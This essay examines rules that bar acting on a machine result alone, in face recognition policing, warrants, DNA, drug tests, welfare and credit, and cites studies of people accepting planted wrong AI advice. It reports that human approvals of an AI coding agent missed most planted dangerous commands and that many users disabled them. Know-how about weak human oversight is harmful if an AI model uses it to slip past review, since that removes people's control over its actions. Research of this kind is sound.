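Officers in London seem to have time for these checks. During a pilot with fixed cameras in Croydon, they made 173 arrests in 24 operations, or one every 35 minutes, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*. They must have handled other alerts too, but about seven arrests per operation doesn't suggest that they had to skip checking documents.

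### A man with several identity documents

Shaun Thompson's case shows that officers can act on a wrong match even when they have time to check it. In February 2024, the Met's system near London Bridge matched Thompson to a picture of his brother, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Officers stopped him and asked him to prove his identity. He showed them several documents, but they held him for 30 minutes, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, South West Londoner reports.

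The officers never arrested him, so they complied with any rule that forbids only arrests based on a match. The Met's figure of no arrests from false alerts would also leave out a stop like his, even if it happened in the same year. But for the person stopped, half an hour under threat of arrest is much closer to detention than to a conversation.

Why might an officer go on trusting an alert after seeing documents that contradict it? With accurate alerts, this can be less foolish than it looks. Suppose 99% of alerts are correct, 2% of wanted people carry a convincing document in another name, and 80% of innocent people carry one in their own. The odds that a person with one such document is the wanted person are:

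$$\frac{0.99}{0.01}\times\frac{0.02}{0.80}\approx 2.5$$

That is a chance of about 71%, so one document would not be enough to clear him. Suppose he has several, which only 0.2% of wanted people could produce, compared with 40% of innocent people. The chance falls to about 33%. On these invented figures, asking Thompson for a fingerprint scan would be sensible because it could settle the question quickly. Threatening him with arrest is harder to defend, because the evidence besides the match suggested that he was somebody else.

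The more accurate the system becomes, the more evidence an innocent person needs to overcome a false alert. A rule could reduce this problem by specifying which documents officers should accept and how long they can hold someone while checking. Otherwise, officers may assume that documents are false whenever they conflict with an alert. In Reno, police arrested a man whose valid identification contradicted a casino's match.

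Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, challenged the Met's policy in court. The High Court dismissed the case in April 2026, finding that the revised policy constrained the technology enough to comply with human rights law, according to Jorgensen and colleagues. The challenge concerned the policy as a whole, so the ruling doesn't settle how much weight an officer should give to a man's documents.

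Jorgensen and colleagues had earlier brought together 30 police officers, community representatives and academics to assess uses of AI in policing. Most groups accepted live facial recognition if police used it only for serious crimes and met other conditions, including human oversight and openness about the results. Across the tools they discussed, participants wanted to know whether the software would help an officer make a decision or effectively make it for her. Arrest counts can't show this, so police would also need to record how often officers let someone go after an alert, and why.

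### Does a handheld check clear innocent people sooner?

According to Big Brother Watch (2026), the Met announced in November 2026 that 100 officers were testing what police call operator-initiated facial recognition on London's streets. An officer photographs someone with a phone app, which compares the face with police databases. Unlike with a live alert, the officer has already met the person when the software returns a result.

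The case for the app is that it could spare people an arrest. London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, said officers could check the details of someone they had stopped without arresting them and taking them to a police station, Computer Weekly reports. This would help an innocent person who has no documents and would otherwise lose several hours. The six-month pilot has a budget of about £763,000.

How much the app helps depends partly on its database. If the database contains only photographs of people police have arrested before, the app can't confirm the name of someone with no arrest record. A search that finds nothing is consistent with that person having given a real name, but also with someone else who isn't in the database having given a false one. The app is better at identifying people already known to police than at confirming that a stranger is telling the truth.

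A bigger database also means more false matches. The Met's live cameras produced a false alert for roughly one passer-by in 300,000. If an app used the same threshold with a database a thousand times larger than the watchlist, and each comparison carried the same risk, about one innocent person in 300 would get a false match. Police could choose a stricter threshold, and a close-up photograph should help, but we can't assume the app would be as accurate as the live system. Liberty Investigates' *Police expand use of facial recognition apps* reports that a Home Office document described a national matching service that could support handheld searches. The department said it had no plans to introduce handheld searches nationally.

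The benefit also depends on whom officers check. Suppose they use the app on 1,000 innocent people whom they would otherwise have arrested to find out who they were. If one in 300 gets a false match, about three get a wrong result and the rest could avoid a trip to the station. But suppose that, because the app is convenient, officers also check 20,000 innocent people whom they would otherwise have let go. About 67 of them would get a false match, and the app would spare none of them an arrest. Big Brother Watch objects to this second use even when the result is correct, because officers can scan people's faces without their consent.

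Merseyside Police, which has put the app on 125 officers' phones in one pilot area, told Liberty Investigates that officers use it only after exhausting other reasonable ways of identifying someone. That condition should keep most checks to people who might otherwise face arrest. It also means an officer looks at a person's documents before she sees the software's result, so a false match can't influence her first reading of them. The Metropolitan Police describes a broader purpose for its own trial, which is to help identify a person "for a law enforcement purpose" or to assess whether someone in detention poses a risk. It is limiting access to a small number of trained frontline and custody officers while it evaluates the app.

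## Have similar rules worked in other fields?

Rules against acting on a machine's result or a preliminary test alone are much older than police facial recognition. They cover welfare payments, hiring, arrest warrants, DNA searches, roadside drug tests and credit scores. Where anyone has measured compliance, it has mostly been poor. Compliance data is hardest to find for the rules that look best designed, so it is easier to explain why such rules fail than to show that any of them works.

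### A call to the agency that holds the warrant

When an officer runs a driver's name through a police database, the computer may return a "hit", a record of an outstanding warrant that seems to be for the same person. The Wisconsin Department of Justice tells its officers that a hit alone "is NOT probable cause to arrest", nearly the same warning that appears on face search reports. But it also gives them a specific next step, which is to contact the agency that entered the record.

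For the FBI's national database, the U.S. Department of Justice requires this confirmation before any official action. The other agency has ten minutes to answer an urgent request and an hour to answer a routine one. Under a U.S. Department of Justice agreement with user agencies, it must confirm that the person is the one named in the record and that the warrant is still outstanding, and decide whether it wants them extradited. Somebody must be available to answer at all hours, according to Nlets' *General Information*, a guide to the network that carries these messages.

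The officer can hold the driver while waiting for confirmation. According to the Illinois State Police, a hit in Illinois is enough to detain someone at the scene, but probable cause for an arrest begins only with documented confirmation. An officer who can hold someone for ten minutes has little reason to skip the call to confirm the hit, and the person answering has no stake in the stop. This is a good design, but how often officers make the arrest before confirmation is unknown.

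Confirmation shows only that the warrant is real. If an officer had stopped Porcha Woodruff for speeding and found the warrant that the Detroit magistrate had signed, Detroit police would have confirmed it. When a warrant rests on a wrong face match, confirming it helps officers carry out the mistaken arrest.

### A DNA test that can rule the suspect out

In forensic genetic genealogy, investigators compare DNA from a crime scene with profiles that members of the public have added to genealogy databases. The search typically finds the culprit's relatives, often distant ones, and genealogists then build family trees to work out who the culprit might be. The U.S. Department of Justice (2019) announced a policy on the technique, effective that November. The Legal Genealogist's *New guidelines emphasize informed consent, notice* quotes the policy's central rule, that agencies "shall not arrest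 a suspect based solely on a genetic association".

That is a sole-basis ban, which by itself would let weak evidence count as a second ground. But the policy also requires comparing the suspect's DNA directly with the sample from the scene.

Like a face search, a genealogy search tends to pick out innocent people who resemble the culprit, in this case because they are related to him. The difference is that a full DNA profile can distinguish even brothers, unless they are identical twins. Suppose a lead has a one-in-six chance of being right, as in the earlier example of face matches, and that an innocent relative would pass the direct comparison once in 10,000 times. If the suspect passes, the odds that he left the sample are:

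$$\frac{1}{5}\times\frac{1}{1/10{,}000}=2{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

A detective's own comparison of two faces moved the same starting odds from 1 in 6 to about 18%.

The DNA comparison isn't strictly independent of the lead, because it uses the same sample from the scene. It is still better evidence than most independent facts about a suspect, because an innocent person would so rarely match. Reusing the same photograph to check a face match is a much bigger problem, because faces are less distinctive than DNA.

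The FBI's DNA database has an even stricter procedure. The Congressional Research Service quotes the Justice Department as explaining that a matching offender's name is released only after the match is confirmed, and that an unconfirmed match generates no lead. A detective can't skip this check because it happens before she learns the suspect's name, whereas in a face search she gets the name first and has to look for the decisive evidence herself.

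### A decisive test that comes too late

Roadside drug tests show that a good follow-up test is not enough. An officer mixes a suspicious substance with chemicals and looks for a colour change. Legal substances can produce the same colour, and error rates have reached 38% in some settings, according to Reason Foundation's *Colorimetric field drug tests are unreliable, lead to wrongful arrests and convictions*. Even manufacturers warn that a laboratory must confirm the result.

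The laboratory test is among the most decisive kinds of evidence, and the person who runs it works for neither the arresting officer nor the defendant. But police can make the arrest before the test, and the result can take months. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Assessing the Reliability and Impact of Presumptive Field Drug Tests* describes how prosecutors may offer a plea deal in the meantime. In a national survey cited by the Reason Foundation, 89% of prosecutors said they accept guilty pleas without laboratory confirmation. Two-thirds of the drug laboratories in the same research said nobody asks them to test the sample when a case ends in a plea.

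Suppose an innocent man can't afford bail, the laboratory needs 90 days to run the test that would clear him, and the prosecutor offers a sentence of 20 days. If he waits for the test, he will spend 70 more days in jail than if he pleads guilty. The prosecutor loses very little by waiting, and a plea closes the case.

Most of these convictions came to light only because Harris County, Texas, kept sending drug evidence to its laboratory after defendants had pleaded guilty. Of the county's 140 exonerations in 2016 and 2017, 94 involved inaccurate field tests, according to the Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *The Field Drug Test Problem*. A county that stopped testing after a plea would have found far fewer errors and might have concluded that its field tests worked well.

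### When the agency has to check its own match

Welfare agencies use computer matching to compare their lists of claimants with other records, such as wages or other benefits. Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, agencies may not cut someone's benefits based on a match alone. The Social Security Administration (1997) tells its staff that they must first verify the data independently and give the person advance notice, although some data is exempt from verification. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022) explains that the person must also have a chance to contest the information.

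The best compliance figures for any of the six rules come from GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (1991). GAO, Congress's auditor, telephoned officials in all 50 states and the District of Columbia in May and June 1990, about five months after the Act began to apply to existing programmes. Of these 51 jurisdictions, 29 had adopted the required 30 days' notice in at least one of three major welfare programmes, and 13 of the other 22 had no immediate plans to. At least 25 used Social Security data without verifying it, and another 14 verified it only if other information made them suspicious. At most 12 were therefore checking every case as the Act required.

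The officials had some reasonable excuses. Federal guidance had arrived late or was unclear, and many expected Congress to relax the rules. Several also saw no point in verifying Social Security benefit amounts when the data came from the agency that paid them. Congress partly agreed, and in November 1990 it let boards within federal agencies waive verification of identities and benefit amounts if they were highly confident in the data. It also allowed shorter notice where a programme's own rules permitted it.

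The same agency's records are less reliable on other matters. GAO's *Computer Matching Act* (2014) cites testimony about a later programme that checked children's citizenship against Social Security records. In the programme's first year, Alabama would have wrongly denied benefits to more than 1,000 children if nobody had verified the results. So whether verification is worth doing depends on which fact is being checked, much as the value of an address depended on which database police had searched.

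The later audits barely address whether officials kept verifying matches. The 2014 audit found that seven federal agencies were applying the Act inconsistently, but its main findings concern agreements between agencies, cost-benefit analyses and annual reports. GAO's *Computer Matching* (1993) had concluded that the Act had little effect on the quality of agencies' decisions and the analyses supporting them. In 2014, staff of the inspectors general at four agencies said that the lengthy approval process discouraged them from matching data at all, as Detroit's new procedure probably discouraged detectives from running face searches.

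### When silence counts as proof

Officials sometimes verify a match by asking the person it concerns. That works if the person replies, but many people don't.

SAVE is a federal database for checking immigration status. In 2025, the Department of Homeland Security linked it to Social Security records and let states upload their voter rolls in bulk. The government says it has since checked more than 65 million voters in 26 states and flagged 28,635 as potential noncitizens, according to NPR's *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks* (2026). Under the standard agreement, election officials are supposed to contact anyone SAVE does not identify as a citizen and ask for proof of citizenship, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *League of Women Voters v. U.S. Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

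The Washington Times (2026) reports that officials still cancelled the registrations of some citizens who had been wrongly flagged and had not answered follow-up queries. In Travis County, Texas, a quarter of the flagged voters had already proved their citizenship. Such errors happen partly because new citizens don't have to tell Social Security about their change in status until they request a new card or claim a benefit.

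Failing to reply to a letter is weak evidence that someone is not a citizen. Suppose, using invented numbers, that SAVE flags 400 people, 100 of them citizens, and officials write to them all. If 40% of the citizens and 90% of the noncitizens fail to reply, officials will cancel the registrations of 40 citizens and 270 noncitizens. The letters are worth sending because they protect the other 60 citizens. But the likelihood ratio of silence is only 90/40, or 2.25. That is closer to the ratio for a lineup containing a lookalike than to the ratio for a fingerprint. About 13% of the people removed would be citizens.

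The district court set the expanded system aside in June 2026 because it broke privacy and administrative law. The court did not decide the claims under the computer matching law, so the case hasn't clarified what verification that law requires. The Supreme Court let the system resume in September while the case continues.

E-Verify, which employers use to check whether new workers may legally work in the United States, adds a further problem, because a worker who doesn't contest a mismatch with government records can lose the job. When there is a mismatch, the employer receives a "tentative nonconfirmation". USCIS, the immigration agency that runs the system, requires the employer to tell the worker promptly and in private, and to let them contest it. The employer may not fire or otherwise penalise the worker until the government resolves the mismatch.

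The employer therefore controls whether the worker hears about the problem. If nobody tells the workers, authorised and unauthorised workers will all stay silent, so their silence doesn't help distinguish them. An employer may also not want to pay to train someone who might soon have to leave.

Since 2008, the research company Westat has asked employers how often they fired workers flagged by E-Verify without telling them about the mismatch, according to its *Findings of the E-Verify Employer Survey* (2016). Employers have a reason to understate this, so the workers' outcomes are better evidence. An earlier Westat evaluation, cited in the American Immigration Council's *Government Agencies and E-Verify* (2012), found that the system wrongly flagged about 0.8% of authorised workers. About 0.3% successfully contested the result and kept their jobs, while 0.5% received an erroneous final rejection,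 so the safeguard failed about five in eight of the authorised workers who needed it.

Tsai's *Worksite Enforcement and E-Verify* reports that Westat later looked at final rejections alone and found that 6% of those issued in the 2009 financial year went to authorised workers. Neither figure measures the rate of employer misconduct, since a worker may hear about a mismatch and still miss the deadline. But Emptrust's *USICS Publishes Report on E Verify*, a vendor's summary of the official findings, attributes some of the wrongful rejections to employers who didn't notify workers or didn't explain the process clearly.

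The government can now also email workers directly about a mismatch, but only if the employer has submitted the worker's email address. This limits the emails' usefulness as a way around an uncooperative employer.

### When does a score make the decision?

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. The word "solely" creates the same difficulty as in a sole-basis ban, because it is unclear whether a decision is still solely automated if a bank clerk looks at a computer's answer and clicks "refuse". *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, by the London barristers' chambers Cloisters, notes that this word had long worried lawyers.

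The EU's highest court, the CJEU, considered the credit scores calculated by the German company SCHUFA in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). SCHUFA sent a score to a bank, and the bank decided whether to grant the loan. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

The judges held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted by the law firm Michalsons. They were also concerned that people would otherwise lose rights, including the right to meaningful information about how the system reached its result. Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never invokes it, according to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*. It has exceptions, and the judges sent the case back to the German court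 to consider whether one applied.

So whether a decision is legally "solely automated" now depends on how people use the result as well as on whether a person is formally involved. This is a much better test than counting the grounds for a decision. A detective who arrests nearly everyone the software picks out is drawing strongly on the match, even if each file also contains a lineup identification. The ruling doesn't bind police investigations, which come under a separate EU directive, but Article 26(10) of the EU's AI Act also uses "solely" for police face searches, and courts could read it the same way.

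The test has a weakness, because people may follow a machine often simply because it is often right. Let *a* be the share of results that a careful person would accept after checking, and *w* the share of the remaining results that the reviewer accepts anyway. If the reviewer accepts all the good results, the share of results followed is:

$$a+(1-a)w$$

Suppose two reviewers accept every correct match, but a careful one also accepts 10% of the wrong matches and a careless one accepts all of them. With live face alerts that are 99% correct, the careful reviewer follows 99.1% and the careless one 100%, which is too small a difference to tell them apart. With detectives' matches that have a one-in-six chance of being right, the careful reviewer follows 25% and the careless one 100%. A high follow rate is therefore a strong warning sign in detectives' searches, the kind that lead-only rules usually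 govern. Police forces could calculate this rate by dividing the number of people they arrest after a lead by the number of people named in leads.

### Does a decisive test make people comply?

The table puts the six rules side by side. The compliance figures measure different things, so they can't produce a ranking.

| Result that is not enough | Required check | Who does it | Does it settle the question? | What skipping it costs the user | Evidence on compliance |
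|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare data match | Verify the data and give notice | The agency that wants to cut benefits | Sometimes | Federal agencies can withhold data | At most 12 of 51 states routinely verified Social Security data in 1990 |
| E-Verify mismatch | Tell the worker and wait for the outcome | The employer tells the worker, and the government resolves it | Usually, if the worker responds | Little, if the worker never finds out | Indirect: about five in eight wrongly flagged workers were finally rejected |
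| Warrant hit | Confirm the record | The agency that entered the warrant | Yes, on whether the warrant is valid | The arrest may lack probable cause | Unknown |
| Genetic genealogy lead | Compare the suspect's DNA directly | A laboratory | Nearly always, on who left the DNA | The case may collapse when the test is done | Unknown |
| Roadside drug test | Test the substance | A laboratory | Yes | Little, if the defendant pleads guilty | 89% of surveyed prosecutors accept pleas without it |
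| Credit score | Decide without drawing strongly on the score | The lender | No | The scoring may be unlawful | A low score led to refusal "in almost all cases" |

The drug cases show that a decisive test doesn't guarantee compliance. Having someone independent do the check doesn't guarantee it either. Prosecutors don't control crime laboratories, but a laboratory can't test a sample until someone sends it. Similarly, the officials who resolve E-Verify mismatches are outside the employer's control, but they can't help until someone tells the worker to call.

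The cost of skipping the check looks more important, though it depends partly on the other two features. Someone who cares only about their own convenience will do the check if:

$$P(\text{result is wrong})\times P(\text{error comes to light})\times\text{penalty}>\text{cost of checking}$$

Suppose 10% of field tests are wrong, arranging a laboratory test takes two hours, and a wrongful conviction that comes to light is as bad for the prosecutor as 200 hours of extra work. If one error in 100 comes to light, the expected penalty for skipping the laboratory test is 0.1 × 0.01 × 200 = 0.2 hours, so the test isn't worth arranging. If the laboratory eventually tests every sample, as in Harris County, the expected penalty rises to 20 hours, even though the penalty for each discovered error is unchanged. A decisive test and an outside checker can make errors much easier to discover, but only if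 someone runs the test whether or not the user wants it.

Most officials also care about innocent people, so this understates how often they will check. But it helps explain the states' behaviour in 1990. The Act barred federal agencies from sharing data with a state they believed was breaking its rules, yet many officials told federal auditors that they were not verifying matches. They apparently didn't expect to lose the data, and complying meant paying people for longer after a match suggested they were ineligible.

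Timing may matter even more than penalties. The warrant rule requires a check before the arrest, and the rules for the FBI's DNA database require one before the detective gets a name. With a roadside test, the arrest comes before the laboratory result, and the plea can too, so the result may be too late to change either. Without compliance figures, it is only a prediction that the warrant and DNA rules work because the check comes first. Auditors could easily test this for warrants by comparing the time of each arrest with the time of the confirmation message.

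### Where the comparison with face matches fails

An officer with a warrant hit knows whom to call to confirm it, and a prosecutor can send a suspected drug to a laboratory. No laboratory can test whether the person in a face match committed the crime. A detective may find decisive evidence in phone records or fingerprints, or may find none. People who write lead-only rules can't name in advance a test that will work in every case, which is partly why the rules use vague phrases like "further investigation".

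Face matches are also more likely to be wrong. SAVE flagged about one voter in 2,300, whereas a face search with a threshold of zero returns candidates every time. The same rate of compliance can therefore do much more harm in a detective unit than in a welfare office, where it might be tolerable. Suppose officials act on 20% of results without checking them, and checking the rest catches every mistake. If 5% of results are wrong, officials will wrongly act on 1% of all results. If five in six are wrong, as in the example of database face matches, they will wrongly act on 17%.

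Mistakes are also easier to correct in some of the other fields. Christopher Gatlin can't get back the 16 months he spent in jail, but a welfare agency can repay money it wrongly withheld. Repayment may still not help a family that has already missed its rent.

Live facial recognition is a closer parallel to the warrant rule, because officers can usually find out within minutes, with a fingerprint scan and a call, who the person is and whether police still want them. A force could adopt the warrant rule almost unchanged. Officers could hold someone briefly where the law allows, but could not make an arrest until they had done both checks.

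Detectives could adopt part of the DNA policy when they already have evidence that a laboratory can test. In Woodbridge, New Jersey, a rule that made police wait for the fingerprint and DNA results might well have spared Nijeer Parks ten days in jail. It would not have helped Gatlin, because the St. Louis detectives had no such evidence to test.

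## Do people check advanced AI's advice before acting on it?

A face search returns only a list of faces, whereas a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, can return a recommendation in plain prose, with reasons and sources. It can propose an arrest or draft the affidavit, so that an officer only has to agree. It can also cover almost any subject, not just who a person in a photograph might be.

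Advice that comes with reasons should be easier to check than a resemblance between two faces. In recent experiments, people caught some wrong advice but followed much of it, and they also rejected a lot of correct advice.

### Puzzles with planted wrong answers

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. They ran three experiments with 1,372 participants, using puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Some participants could consult a chatbot, but they didn't know that the researchers had set it to give either the right answer or a confident wrong one (Wharton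 Executive Education, 2026).

Participants accepted about 73% of the wrong answers and rejected about 20%, according to Metodo Viral's *Cognitive surrender in decision-making*. Lack of expertise can't explain why they accepted so many, since anyone can check these answers with a little arithmetic.

The 73% figure overstates the harm, however. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender* reports that people who received wrong advice got about 31% of the puzzles right. Brian's Newsletter's *The AI Mind Trick* puts the drop at about 15 percentage points, so people without the chatbot must have got only about 46% right. Many who accepted a wrong answer would have reached one anyway. Right advice raised accuracy by about 25 points. If *p* is the share of advice that is right, and these effects stay the same whatever *p* is, having the chatbot helps on average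 when:

$$25p-15(1-p)>0, \quad\text{or}\quad p>0.375$$

So even a fairly poor adviser can improve people's average results while leading them into mistakes they would not have made alone. That improvement does not help someone whom police arrest because of one of those mistakes.

The chatbot also made people more confident, even when its advice was wrong, so an officer's confidence wouldn't show whether she had checked the advice. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow bad advice, and people who enjoy hard thinking were better at rejecting it. Incentives and feedback seem to encourage checking, according to a machine-written summary posted by Greenfield Community College. Detectives may get very little such feedback.

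### Doctors who followed bad advice and refused good advice

Trials with doctors are a better guide to how professionals behave. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

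Physicians whose advice contained planted errors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning and the others scored 84.9%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the gap in those cases was about 28 points. Not all of this gap comes from following bad advice, because a physician who spotted an error had to work out the case alone, while physicians in the other group had sound advice on it. The training clearly wasn't enough to keep physicians from following bad advice, though it may have helped, since the trial had no untrained group for comparison.

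In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The physicians answered alone, then saw an AI system's answer with its sources and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. In the 171 cases where the physician was wrong at first and the AI was right, the physician switched to the right answer 64% of the time. In the 48 cases where the physician was right at first and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 65% of the time.

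The researchers reasonably conclude that the physicians did not defer blindly to the AI, though doing so would have given them more right answers on these questions. Based on the published counts, the AI was right 87.5% of the time, about five percentage points more often than the physicians' final answers. In the 219 cases where only the AI or the physician was right at first, physicians ended up with the right answer 141 times. They would have been right 171 times if they had always accepted the AI's answer.

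Earlier trials found the same reluctance to use good advice. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 physicians, some of whom could use GPT-4. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a 2026 trial in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses, but doctors working with the AI weren't clearly better than the AI alone.

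These results don't carry over directly to police work. In the trials, the doctor and the model worked from the same written case, so the doctor's review was a second opinion on the same facts, much like a detective comparing the two photographs again. At its best, a lead-only rule makes the detective look for facts that the AI didn't have, such as phone records. Those facts could expose a mistake even if the AI is better than she is at weighing the evidence they both have.

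### Do reasons, training or experience help?

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether each cited source supported the AI's answer. When the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they gave up their own answer in 15 of 23 cases if they thought at least one source supported the AI, but in only 2 of 25 if they thought none did.

A source that seems to support an answer is some evidence that the answer is right, but not much. Three physicians rated the sources for each of 192 questions, and the researchers went by the majority. Their percentages imply that the AI had apparent support for 143 of its 168 right answers and 11 of its 24 wrong ones. The likelihood ratio is:

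$$\frac{143/168}{11/24}\approx 1.9$$

That isn't far above the 1.5 assumed for the lineup in the corner-shop example, and the weakness is similar. The software that produced the answer also picked the sources, so the sources aren't independent of it. An officer who finds an AI system's reasons convincing has learned a little about whether the advice is right, but she could easily mistake this for corroboration.

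*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and can increase trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to check. But *Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) concludes that physicians are unlikely to adopt a model's conclusions in high-risk cases without a transparent justification. Explanations therefore seem to do more to persuade people to accept advice than to help them notice mistakes.

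Experience gives some protection against wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists classified 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Decades of practice might therefore help a detective resist a bad recommendation, but she could still follow it about half the time.

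### Signing a report that software drafted

Police already use language models to write reports. Draft One, made by the police equipment company Axon, turns audio from an officer's body camera into a draft. The officer must read it, correct it and take responsibility for the result. This resembles a lead-only rule, since the software's output isn't supposed to count until a person has checked it.

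The share of each draft that officers change would be a useful measure of compliance, but EFF, a digital rights group, found that Draft One saves neither its draft nor any edited version. The officer copies the text into the police report, and the draft disappears when the window closes.

The evidence on how long officers spend on reports is ambiguous. A randomised trial in one police department, cited by the ACLU (2024), found that officers who used the software didn't write reports any faster. Police in Anchorage, Alaska, had a similar experience, and EFF reports that reviewing the drafts used up some of the time the software saved. This could mean that officers check the drafts carefully, or that they have to add a lot because the software works from audio and misses anything an officer saw but didn't mention aloud.

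Police in Arvada, Colorado, told Westword (2025) that Draft One had made report writing 50% to 60% more efficient. In a demonstration there for a journalist, an officer finished editing a draft within ten minutes and noticed that a "vape pen" had become a "bank pen". He may be less thorough at the end of a night shift.

Researchers have measured how often people in other jobs edit AI output. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant that gathered evidence and drafted reports for analysts investigating security alerts on a university's network. The analysts reused its output in more than 90% of cases. They may well have checked it first, because most alerts are harmless and the assistant presented its evidence in a format they were used to. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) describes a more worrying case, in which people looking for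 faults in generative AI submitted 150 of 160 AI-drafted reports without edits. One of them said of working with the AI, "i didn't spend much time actually thinking about it."

A polished draft may also hide how little work went into it. In *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (2025), the developers of another drafting system had 24 experts compare 113 pairs of police reports without knowing which ones the system had helped to write. The experts rated the assisted reports significantly higher for terminology and coherence, with smaller gains on the other four measures. A supervisor who judges a report by how well it reads could therefore approve a weak one.

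### When a judge learns that AI wrote the account

In November 2026, Arizona judge Daniel Fenzel, a court commissioner, released a suspected drunk driver. He had no way to tell how much of the arrest report the trooper had checked. The trooper reported a speed of 100 miles per hour, a smell of alcohol, open containers and six out of six signs of intoxication in roadside tests, which would normally be ample for probable cause. But the report ended with a statement that the trooper had used a tool called Truleo AI and that the content reflected "the officer's own observations and recollections". Fenzel said he was "unable to meaningfully weigh" whether AI had written the factual allegations, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026).

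The state's Department of Public Safety has a much more specific rule for checking drafts than most police forces have for face matches. Troopers must compare the draft with body-camera footage, verify times, names, locations and actions, and correct any errors. A supervisor must then review the report. The trooper may have made these checks, but if the same closing statement appears on every report, it gave Fenzel no evidence of whether the trooper had.

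Fenzel raised the same concern in a second case, a domestic violence arrest in Gilbert, according to Focal News' *Maricopa County Attorney's Office Issues AI Disclosure Guidance* (2026). Grigg's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* (2026) reports that the county's prosecutors have since emailed police proposed wording for their disclosures. Better wording could show a judge which parts the software drafted, but the judge would still have to take the officer's word that she had checked them.

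The ruling also gives police a reason not to disclose their use of AI, because disclosure could lead to the release of their suspects. A department that says nothing avoids that risk unless someone finds out, which may never happen if the product deletes its drafts.

The case of an immigration agent in the Chicago area is worse because the software had so little to work from. In a footnote to a November 2025 opinion, Judge Sara Ellis described body-camera video of the agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a use-of-force report. The agent supplied one brief sentence and several images, according to *ICE agents using AI 'may explain the inaccuracy of these reports'* (Lauer, 2025). Ellis had found discrepancies between the official accounts and the footage, and wrote that this use of ChatGPT might explain them, but she did not establish that it did.

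Courts judge a use of force largely by what the officer perceived at the time, which ChatGPT had no way of knowing. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, told Lauer that such a request is "begging it to make up facts". A lead-only rule would not have applied, because the agent had already acted and used the AI afterwards to justify the action.

AI-written reports could also undermine lead-only rules for face matches. Suppose a detective has a match and must describe her other evidence in an affidavit. If a language model drafts that description from a few notes, it may make a hesitant witness sound certain, and the judge will see evidence that appears to support the match independently. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, told ASIS International, an association of security professionals, that with AI-written reports "the algorithm is generating the suspicion".

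### Approving what an AI agent proposes

An AI agent can act as well as advise, for example by running commands on a computer. Many agents ask a person for approval before each action, so their makers can count how often people approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of these requests.

As with live face alerts, that doesn't prove people are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. To test how carefully people check, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

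Anthropic used these figures to argue for replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful.

Many users have removed the check. About half of those who run the agent from a command line have written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and nearly all of these users have a rule broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off.

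Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its individual requests. This suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how many mistakes they catch, since a user may reject a plan only because they wanted something else. Plans come up less often than commands, and their consequences are easier to understand.

The nearest police equivalent to approving a stream of commands would be a detective approving every database search, records request and line of an affidavit that an agent proposes. Going by Anthropic's figures, she would be paying the least attention by the time the agent proposed an arrest.

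### Which results apply to current models?

The experiments differ in the age of the AI and in where its mistakes came from.

| Who took part | AI system | What happened when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 27 radiologists | Simulated advice, not a language model | The most experienced got 45.5% right, down from 82.3% |
| 44 physicians in Pakistan | ChatGPT-4o with planted errors | They scored 14 points lower than physicians with unaltered advice |
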